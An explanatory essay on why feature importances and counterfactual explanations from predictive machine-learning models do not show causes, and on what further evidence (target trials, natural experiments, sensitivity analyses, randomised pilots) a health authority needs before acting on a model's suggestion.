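*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article on medical research methods, warns that readers often assume that a model's important features cause disease, and that authors may describe them as causes without noticing.

In *Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis* (van Dee, Kia and colleagues, 2023), the methods section states that a counterfactual explanation "defines a causal scenario" and that such reasoning helps us understand causal relationships. The model predicted whether 66 patients' symptoms would go into remission, based on 179 measures. To explain it, van Dee and colleagues took 48 yes-or-no items from a psychiatric interview, reversed them one at a time and calculated

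effect = predicted chance of remission with "yes" − predicted chance with "no"

This is the difference between two outputs of the model, with every other input unchanged, so the altered inputs can describe a patient who couldn't exist. For example, the method can remove recurrent depression from a patient's inputs but leave recurrent depression "with melancholic features".

For a typical patient, current depression lowered the predicted chance of remission by about 5 percentage points. Recent suicidality and substance abuse each raised it by about 5. Van Dee and colleagues don't believe that being suicidal helps people recover from psychosis. They suggest that patients who understand their illness better may be both more likely to recover and more likely to be suicidal, or that suicidal patients may get more intensive treatment, as the pneumonia patients with asthma did. They add that only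 13 patients were suicidal and 14 had abused substances, so the results could be due to chance.

The depression result needs the same caution, even though it sounds more sensible. Van Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show why other psychiatric conditions are associated with a worse outcome, and that they found no studies of whether treating those conditions improves the outcome. The causal wording in their methods section is therefore much stronger than their interpretation of the results. A reader who looked only at the methods and the chart of effects could easily miss this.

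Das, Sarker and colleagues (2025) mostly examine which features influence a model's classification, although their title, which begins *Breast Cancer Prediction Using Rotation Forest Algorithm*, also refers to "the Influential Causes". They used data on 116 women, 64 of whom had breast cancer, and ran DiCE on several women whom the model had misclassified. They concluded that body mass index (BMI) and blood glucose were the most influential features.

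Of the 12 counterfactuals they list for four of these women, glucose changes in seven, BMI in six, and three other features in three each. Ranking features by these counts resembles the mistake that seven of Xuan and colleagues' nine interviewees made. Counterfactuals for the same woman can also change a feature in opposite directions. One woman without cancer had a BMI of 38.6, the highest in the data, and the model wrongly predicted that she had cancer. It would have classified her correctly if her BMI had been 32.3 and her glucose lower, but also if her BMI had been 68 and her level of adiponectin, a hormone, slightly higher.

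Das and colleagues support their conclusion with earlier research that links obesity and high glucose to breast cancer. That research may be right, but a model that predicts no cancer at a BMI of 68 doesn't add to the evidence. The limitations they list include the small dataset and the lack of a comparison with SHAP or LIME, but not causation.

Causal language also appears in papers that propose new methods. *RealAC* (2025) credits counterfactual explanations with "causal insights" and confuses two senses of "counterfactual" by placing them on the third rung of Pearl's causal hierarchy, which is for causal counterfactuals. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) describes Pearl's three steps, notes how hard it is to build a structural causal model, and recasts the problem as classifying patients into two groups. It justifies this by pointing out that a model's inputs directly cause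 its predictions, which is true, but a treatment plan depends on what causes a patient to recover.

These examples don't show how common such language is, and some researchers avoid it. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of births after fertility treatment, states that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age isn't evidence that changing either would change the chance of a live birth. This is more specific than a general reminder about correlation because it names the features readers are most likely to misinterpret.

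## What evidence turns a suggestion into a recommendation

Researchers disagree about how much a health ministry can do with an accurate predictive model alone. Some hold that choosing an action always requires causal inference, while others think this requirement would exclude useful tools. The further evidence a ministry needs before acting on a suggested intervention depends on who is right.

### Does choosing an action require causal inference?

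Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. They define counterfactual prediction as predicting what would happen in the world if people acted differently, and argue that choosing between actions requires it. An earlier hospital stay may help a model predict very accurately which patients with heart failure will die within five years, but that doesn't mean that refusing to admit patients would save lives.

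Their main argument is that estimating an effect requires knowledge that isn't in the data, because someone has to know which variables to adjust for. Software can fit a predictive model and measure its accuracy without further help once analysts have chosen the inputs and the output. But an automatic procedure for estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths would probably include birthweight, because it predicts those deaths well. Smoking lowers birthweight, and among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others. A likely reason is that the other causes of low birthweight, such as birth defects, are more dangerous. An analyst who adjusted for birthweight might conclude that smoking protects small babies, and the model's accuracy would not reveal the error.

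Hernán and colleagues have their students compete to build the best predictive model. They can't hold the same contest for causal estimates, because there is often no objective way to tell which estimate is closest to the truth. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that predicting well doesn't guarantee a sound estimate of an effect, nor does a sound estimate guarantee useful predictions about individuals.

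Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, find it very plausible that predicting the result of an intervention requires causal knowledge, but they object to turning this belief into a rule for research. Some epidemiologists would limit machine learning to calculations within a causal analysis that humans have already designed. Broadbent and Grote think researchers should also be free to adjust a model until it predicts well, using theory only where it improves accuracy.

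They reject several reasons for the stricter rule. If "causal" means "true under intervention", then any correct prediction about an intervention is causal by definition, however researchers arrived at it. A rule based on a theory of causation would tie science to an unsettled philosophical debate. Doubts about opaque models justify caution but not the stricter rule, since people also rely on anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. And if looking for causes is usually the quickest way to find something that works, that is a reason to do it often, but it doesn't justify requiring it every time.

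Broadbent and Grote think causal analysis also has a drawback, because researchers have to define their variables before they start. "Obesity" may turn out to be several conditions, and it both causes and results from inactivity, which is hard to draw in a diagram without loops. They imagine a model that recommends an odd mixture of food-price rules, exercise prescriptions and television programmes for one region. In their example, the mixture reduces obesity, though nobody can explain why.

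It is unclear how the model could have learned this. If no region has ever tried the mixture, the data contain no direct evidence about its effect. If some regions have tried it, they probably differ from the rest in other ways. A ministry also can't rerun an epidemic to test the mixture. Programs that play the board game Go do find strange moves that work, but Hernán and colleagues point out that such a program knows all the rules and can experiment by playing as many games as it needs.

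A randomised trial would show whether the mixture works, even if nobody could explain why. Hernán and colleagues agree that randomisation gives an unbiased estimate of an average effect without detailed causal knowledge. Broadbent and Grote therefore have a good argument for using models to propose unfamiliar policies, but a much weaker one for adopting them untested. They advise caution, and knew of no application of their approach to a classic public-health problem.

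Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, defend purely predictive models under two conditions. *Robustness* means the model stays accurate when the data change in reasonable ways. *Control* means people can learn from the model how and when to intervene. A model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care comes close to meeting both, because the monitoring equipment changes little and doctors already know how to treat a patient when the alarm sounds. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from internet searches, failed on robustness. When flu was in the news, more people searched for it, and the system greatly overestimated the number of cases.

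Grote and Buchholz also criticise causal methods, which often assume that there are no hidden confounders. They add that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and that social life may lack causal patterns that hold from one place to another. These are real problems, but they affect a ministry's decision whichever method it uses, and ignoring confounding does not remove its effects.

In the intensive care example, doctors' control over the outcome comes from their knowledge of treatments, not from the model. Grote and Buchholz accept that predictive models are most useful when people already know the right intervention, and that changing a whole health system may require causal inference. A counterfactual explanation names something to change, but it shows only how to control the model's output, not the real outcome.

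### Deciding whom to help and deciding what helps

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, describe decisions for which prediction is enough. Someone who sees dark clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs a forecast. A policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write a for the action, Y for the rain and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The benefit of doing slightly more of a is

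dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and only the first term remains. The size of that term depends on whether it rains, which a forecast can estimate. If getting wet is as bad as losing $10 and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $2, a person should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For the rain dance, the first term is only the cost of the dancers, and the decision depends on ∂Y/∂a, which a forecast doesn't estimate.

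Taking an umbrella also relies on a causal fact, but everyone already knows that umbrellas keep people dry. Prediction works well in public health when the equivalent fact is just as secure. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a city where 5% of homes have lead hazards. If a model is right about 30% of the homes it flags, inspecting 1,000 flagged homes will find about 300 hazards, compared with about 50 if the homes were chosen at random. The inspectors know what to do about lead, so the city only needs to know where to send them.

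Even then, the people at highest risk aren't always the ones who benefit most. Suppose a nursing team can make 1,000 home visits, with these invented effects:

| Group | Risk of death without a visit | Risk with a visit | Deaths prevented by 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very frail patients | 40% | 39% | 10 |
| Patients with untreated high blood pressure | 15% | 10% | 50 |

Assigning nurses by people's predicted risk if they get no visit would send every nurse to the first group and save 40 fewer lives, even if the predictions were accurate. Predicted risk is enough to decide whom to help only if the help works about equally well for everyone, or if the benefit rises with the risk.

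Using a prediction can also make outcomes worse while the model seems to work. Suppose treatment raises survival from 10% to 30% among patients with fast-growing tumours. A model fitted when everyone received treatment correctly gives these patients a 30% chance of survival. If the hospital then treats only patients with a predicted chance of at least 50%, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 10%. The model's ranking looks more accurate because the patients it ranked lowest now do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore recommends judging such models mainly by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes.

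### Testing for heart attacks

Two of Kleinberg's co-authors, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, published a 2022 study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Grote and Buchholz use it as their main example of prediction guiding health policy. The tests look for blocked arteries around the heart and can be costly and invasive, but missing a heart attack can be fatal. A test is useful mainly if the patient has a blockage, so the decision looks like the one about the umbrella.

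Mullainathan and Obermeyer used records of about 250,000 emergency visits to a large academic hospital. They trained a model to predict the result of a test from the information available when the doctor decided whether to order it, then applied the model to patients outside the training data. Doctors had tested many patients with a low predicted risk and left many with a high predicted risk untested.

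The doctors could still have been right. Untested patients have no test results, and the doctors might have seen something that wasn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to patients over the next 30 days. Untested patients with a high predicted risk did go on to have serious heart problems, so the doctors hadn't simply known that these patients were safe. They also looked at the patients' ages and whether they had had an electrocardiogram, in case doctors had considered them too frail to test.

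The study also needed causal evidence, because a patient who was ill would not necessarily have benefited from a test. Some emergency shifts tested more patients than others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive, so which shift they got was close to random. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift that tested more, whereas low-risk patients gained no clear benefit. The researchers then found the same pattern of overtesting and undertesting in national insurance data, although those records contained much less detail about each patient.

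Staff who tested less cut back on testing high-risk patients as much as low-risk ones. This counts against rewarding doctors who test less, a policy health economists often propose because they blame overtesting on payment for each test. The policy could save money while leaving more heart attacks undetected.

The study was less informative about what to do instead. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted risk used 224. Doctors also seemed to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Showing them the predicted risk might help, but Grote and Buchholz note that nobody has good rules for when a doctor should overrule the model, and that inexperienced doctors tend to follow such advice blindly. A hospital would need to test such a tool before recommending it.

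### From "more clinics" to a question that a trial could answer

The heart-attack study started with a known action, but a search for counterfactual explanations starts with a feature, so more work is needed. Suppose a model would predict lower mortality for a district if it had 1.5 clinics per 10,000 people instead of 1.0. As in the earlier clinic example, the model's slope for clinic density may be several times too large or have the wrong sign.

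Someone first has to name an action and who will take it. A health authority could reach 1.5 clinics per 10,000 people by building clinics, by paying private doctors to open them, or by dividing each large clinic into smaller ones with the same staff. All three change the model's input in the same way, but the last provides no extra care. A usable proposal might be for the regional health authority to open a clinic with two doctors and four nurses in each district that has fewer than one clinic per 10,000 people, and to fund it for ten years. The authority also has to say where the staff will come from, so that it doesn't take them from the next district.

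The next step is to diagram the assumed causes. Deprivation and past mortality may affect both where the authority opens clinics and how many people die later, so the analysis should adjust for them. A new clinic may also raise vaccination rates and lead to earlier diagnoses, which prevent deaths. Adjusting for those would remove part of the clinic's benefit from the estimate, much as adjusting for birthweight distorts the estimated effect of smoking. The officials who decide where clinics go can supply some of the causal knowledge that the data can't.

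Analysts can then describe the trial they would like to run, which epidemiologists call the *target trial*, and imitate it with existing records. Hernán and colleagues teach their students to do this, and they consider a causal question poorly defined if nobody can turn it into such a trial. For the clinics, the two versions might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Ideal trial | Imitation with existing records |
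|---|---|---|
| Districts | Fewer than one clinic per 10,000 people | The same |
| Options | Open a clinic this year, or don't | The same |
| Who gets a clinic | A lottery decides | Officials decided, so analysts adjust for deprivation, age and past mortality |
| Start of follow-up | The start of that year | The same |
| Outcome | Deaths over the next five years | The same, from death registers |

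The main difference, shown in the third row, is that a lottery would balance even unrecorded causes of death between the two groups on average, while adjustment deals only with recorded causes.

Research on hormone therapy after menopause shows why the other rows matter. Observational studies convinced many doctors that the therapy protected women from heart disease, until a large trial found in 2002 that it didn't. Many of those studies included women who were already taking hormones when follow-up began, and so left out women who had a heart attack soon after starting. In 2008, Hernán and co-authors reanalysed one of the largest studies, counting from the time women started therapy, and got results much closer to the trial's. A study of existing clinics could have the same flaw, because it would leave out those that struggled and closed.

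### Looking for a natural experiment

Sometimes the way a government introduces a policy provides a better comparison than adjustment can. *Machine learning and public health policy evaluation* describes several methods for this. One of them, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time instead of levels. Here are some invented death rates per 100,000 people:

| | Before | After | Change |
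|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that got a clinic | 900 | 850 | −50 |
| Districts that didn't | 700 | 680 | −20 |

After the clinics open, deaths fall by 50 per 100,000 in the districts that have them and by 20 per 100,000 in the others, which suggests that the clinics prevented 30 deaths per 100,000. Comparing only the death rates after opening makes the clinics look harmful, because the districts that have them still have 170 more deaths per 100,000 than the others.

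This is right only if mortality in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the clinics. If the authority had chosen districts just after an unusually bad year, mortality there might have fallen by 40 anyway, and the clinics would have prevented only 10 deaths. Analysts can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. The method also needs districts without the policy for comparison, so it doesn't suit a policy that starts everywhere at once.

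Another method, regression discontinuity, uses a cut-off. If the government funds clinics only in districts with a deprivation score of at least 60, districts that score 59 and 61 should be similar except for the funding. An abrupt change in mortality at 60 is good evidence that the funding had an effect, provided no other programme starts at the same score. The estimate applies to districts near the cut-off and may not hold for the most deprived ones.

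An experiment of the first kind occurred when the US government opened community health centers in different counties at different times between 1965 and 1974. The economists Martha Bailey and Andrew Goodman-Bacon compared these counties and estimated in 2015 that, within ten years, the centers had lowered mortality among people aged 50 and over by about 2%. Before relying on this estimate, a ministry today would have to check whether its districts have as little medical care as poor American counties had in the 1960s.

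The effect may also differ widely between places. If clinics prevent 60 deaths per 100,000 in rural districts and none in cities, an authority that relies on the average of 30 would build half of them in cities, where they prevent no deaths. Analysts should choose a few subgroups in advance, with a reason for each. If they test 20 independent subgroups in which clinics have no effect, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

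### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Observational estimates may still be wrong because of something that nobody recorded. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong that something would have to be to change the conclusion. One popular version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose that, after adjustment, the risk of death is 1.5 times as high in districts without a new clinic as in those with one. Then

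E-value = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 1.5 + 0.87 = 2.37

A hidden confounder could explain away the whole association if it were associated with both the lack of a clinic and death by risk ratios of at least 2.37 each, beyond everything the analysts had already adjusted for. If both associations were weaker than that, it couldn't. The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can produce. If its two associations are r₁ and r₂, it can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

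r₁ × r₂ / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

If both of the confounder's associations are 2.37, this is 5.6/3.73, or 1.5. If one is 5, the other needs to be only 1.7 to give the same result.

Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, this E-value is 1.1 + √(1.1 × 0.1) = 1.43, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

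John Ioannidis and co-authors criticised the E-value in 2019, partly because it is so easy to calculate that researchers may report it without thinking about actual confounders. The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it adds no new information about the study. Whether 2.37 is reassuring depends on the subject. Few unrecorded factors may be that strong once a study has adjusted for income, age and past illness, but without those adjustments deprivation could easily be that strong. Several weaker confounders together can also bias the result as much as one strong one.

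The E-value can also exaggerate how easily confounding could explain a result, because it is based on the worst case for how common the confounder is. Suppose a confounder is present in 24% of districts without a clinic and 10% of those with one, and multiplies the risk of death by 2.37. It would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.17, even though its associations with clinic access and with death are both close to the E-value. The E-value also covers only confounding, not other problems such as districts failing to record deaths. Naming the most likely confounder, such as deprivation, and estimating its strength from other studies is more useful.

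### Piloting the clinics

If the evidence still favours clinics, the authority can test them as it builds them. If 200 districts qualify and it can afford 40 clinics a year, it can draw lots for the order and compare the early districts with those still waiting. Every district can still get a clinic eventually. The lottery also deals with hidden confounders, whereas a sensitivity analysis can only show how much they might matter.

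A pilot in two or three districts would show whether the authority can recruit staff and whether patients come, but it would be too small to show whether fewer people die. In a district of 100,000 people with 900 deaths a year, chance typically changes the yearly count by about 30 (the square root of 900), which is as large as the clinic's expected effect.

Even if an intervention is proven to work, the money might do more good elsewhere. If a clinic costs $3 million a year and prevents 30 deaths a year, it costs $100,000 per death prevented. The authority should compare this with vaccination, home visits or anything else it could fund.

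### What causal machine learning adds

Newer methods use machine learning to estimate effects directly. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues recommend two approaches for public agencies. *Counterfactual prediction*, in the causal sense, estimates each person's outcome under each available option. *Policy learning* searches for the assignment rule with the best average outcome. With good data, either approach could show that the nurses in the earlier example should visit patients with high blood pressure first.

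A common technique, double machine learning, first predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the recorded confounders, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. In the clinic example, it would check whether districts with more clinics than their deprivation predicts also have fewer deaths than it predicts. This recovers the true effect of −0.5 if deprivation is in the data. If it isn't, and there is nothing else to adjust for, the estimate is still −2.0. A more flexible model can improve the adjustment only for confounders that have been measured.

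Past decisions also limit what these methods can estimate. If an authority has never opened a clinic in a city, its records can't show what effect one would have there, and a model that gives an estimate anyway is extrapolating. Analysts can't check these estimates directly, as with any causal estimate. Lu and colleagues, who make no causal claim for their "policy optimizer", tested how accurately it predicted outcomes in two databases of Covid policies. That test doesn't show whether the policy the optimizer ranks first would do best.

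Grote and Buchholz knew of no public-health application of stable learning, a method for finding relationships that hold across different environments. Causal machine learning is probably most reliable on data from randomised trials, where it can be used to find subgroups that benefit more without also having to deal with confounding.

### Explanations as checks and as hypotheses

Counterfactual explanations can be used more securely to find mistakes in a model. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a system that predicts which police officers will be involved in unjustified incidents. Investigators decide whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened, so the model must not use a code recording their decision as an input. If an officer's predicted risk would have been low with a different code, the developers know that information from the future has leaked into the model. They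 don't need causal evidence to find this mistake, because it is in the model itself.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also think explanations can help experts decide how to intervene. A student might be at risk of not graduating because of bullying, illness or a long journey to school, each of which calls for different help. A teacher could use the features behind a prediction to decide where to look first. But the researchers note that such explanations aren't truly causal, and they knew of no study that had tested this use in public administration.

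Machine learning can find patterns that experts have missed. Broadbent and Grote mention models that detected unexpected signs of a person's sex and heart risk in images of the retina. But finding a new sign of risk doesn't by itself show how to reduce that risk. Grote and Buchholz observe that explanations of this kind played almost no part in the heart-attack study, which relied on comparisons between models and on patients' later health.

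Nobody seems to have shown that counterfactual explanations produce better policy ideas than other sources. One could test this by running a counterfactual search on data from before a set of large trials and checking whether it favours the interventions that the trials later found effective. The results should be compared with a list from epidemiologists, since even a random list will contain some good ideas.

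The quality of the suggestions matters because evaluations make mistakes. Suppose that studies detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of useless policies. If 30 of 100 suggested policies work, 24 of them will test positive, along with 3 or 4 useless ones, so about 87% of the policies that test positive work. If only 10 work, 8 will test positive, along with 4 or 5 useless ones, and the share falls to 64%. A search that produces many weak suggestions therefore wastes research money and makes each positive result less trustworthy.
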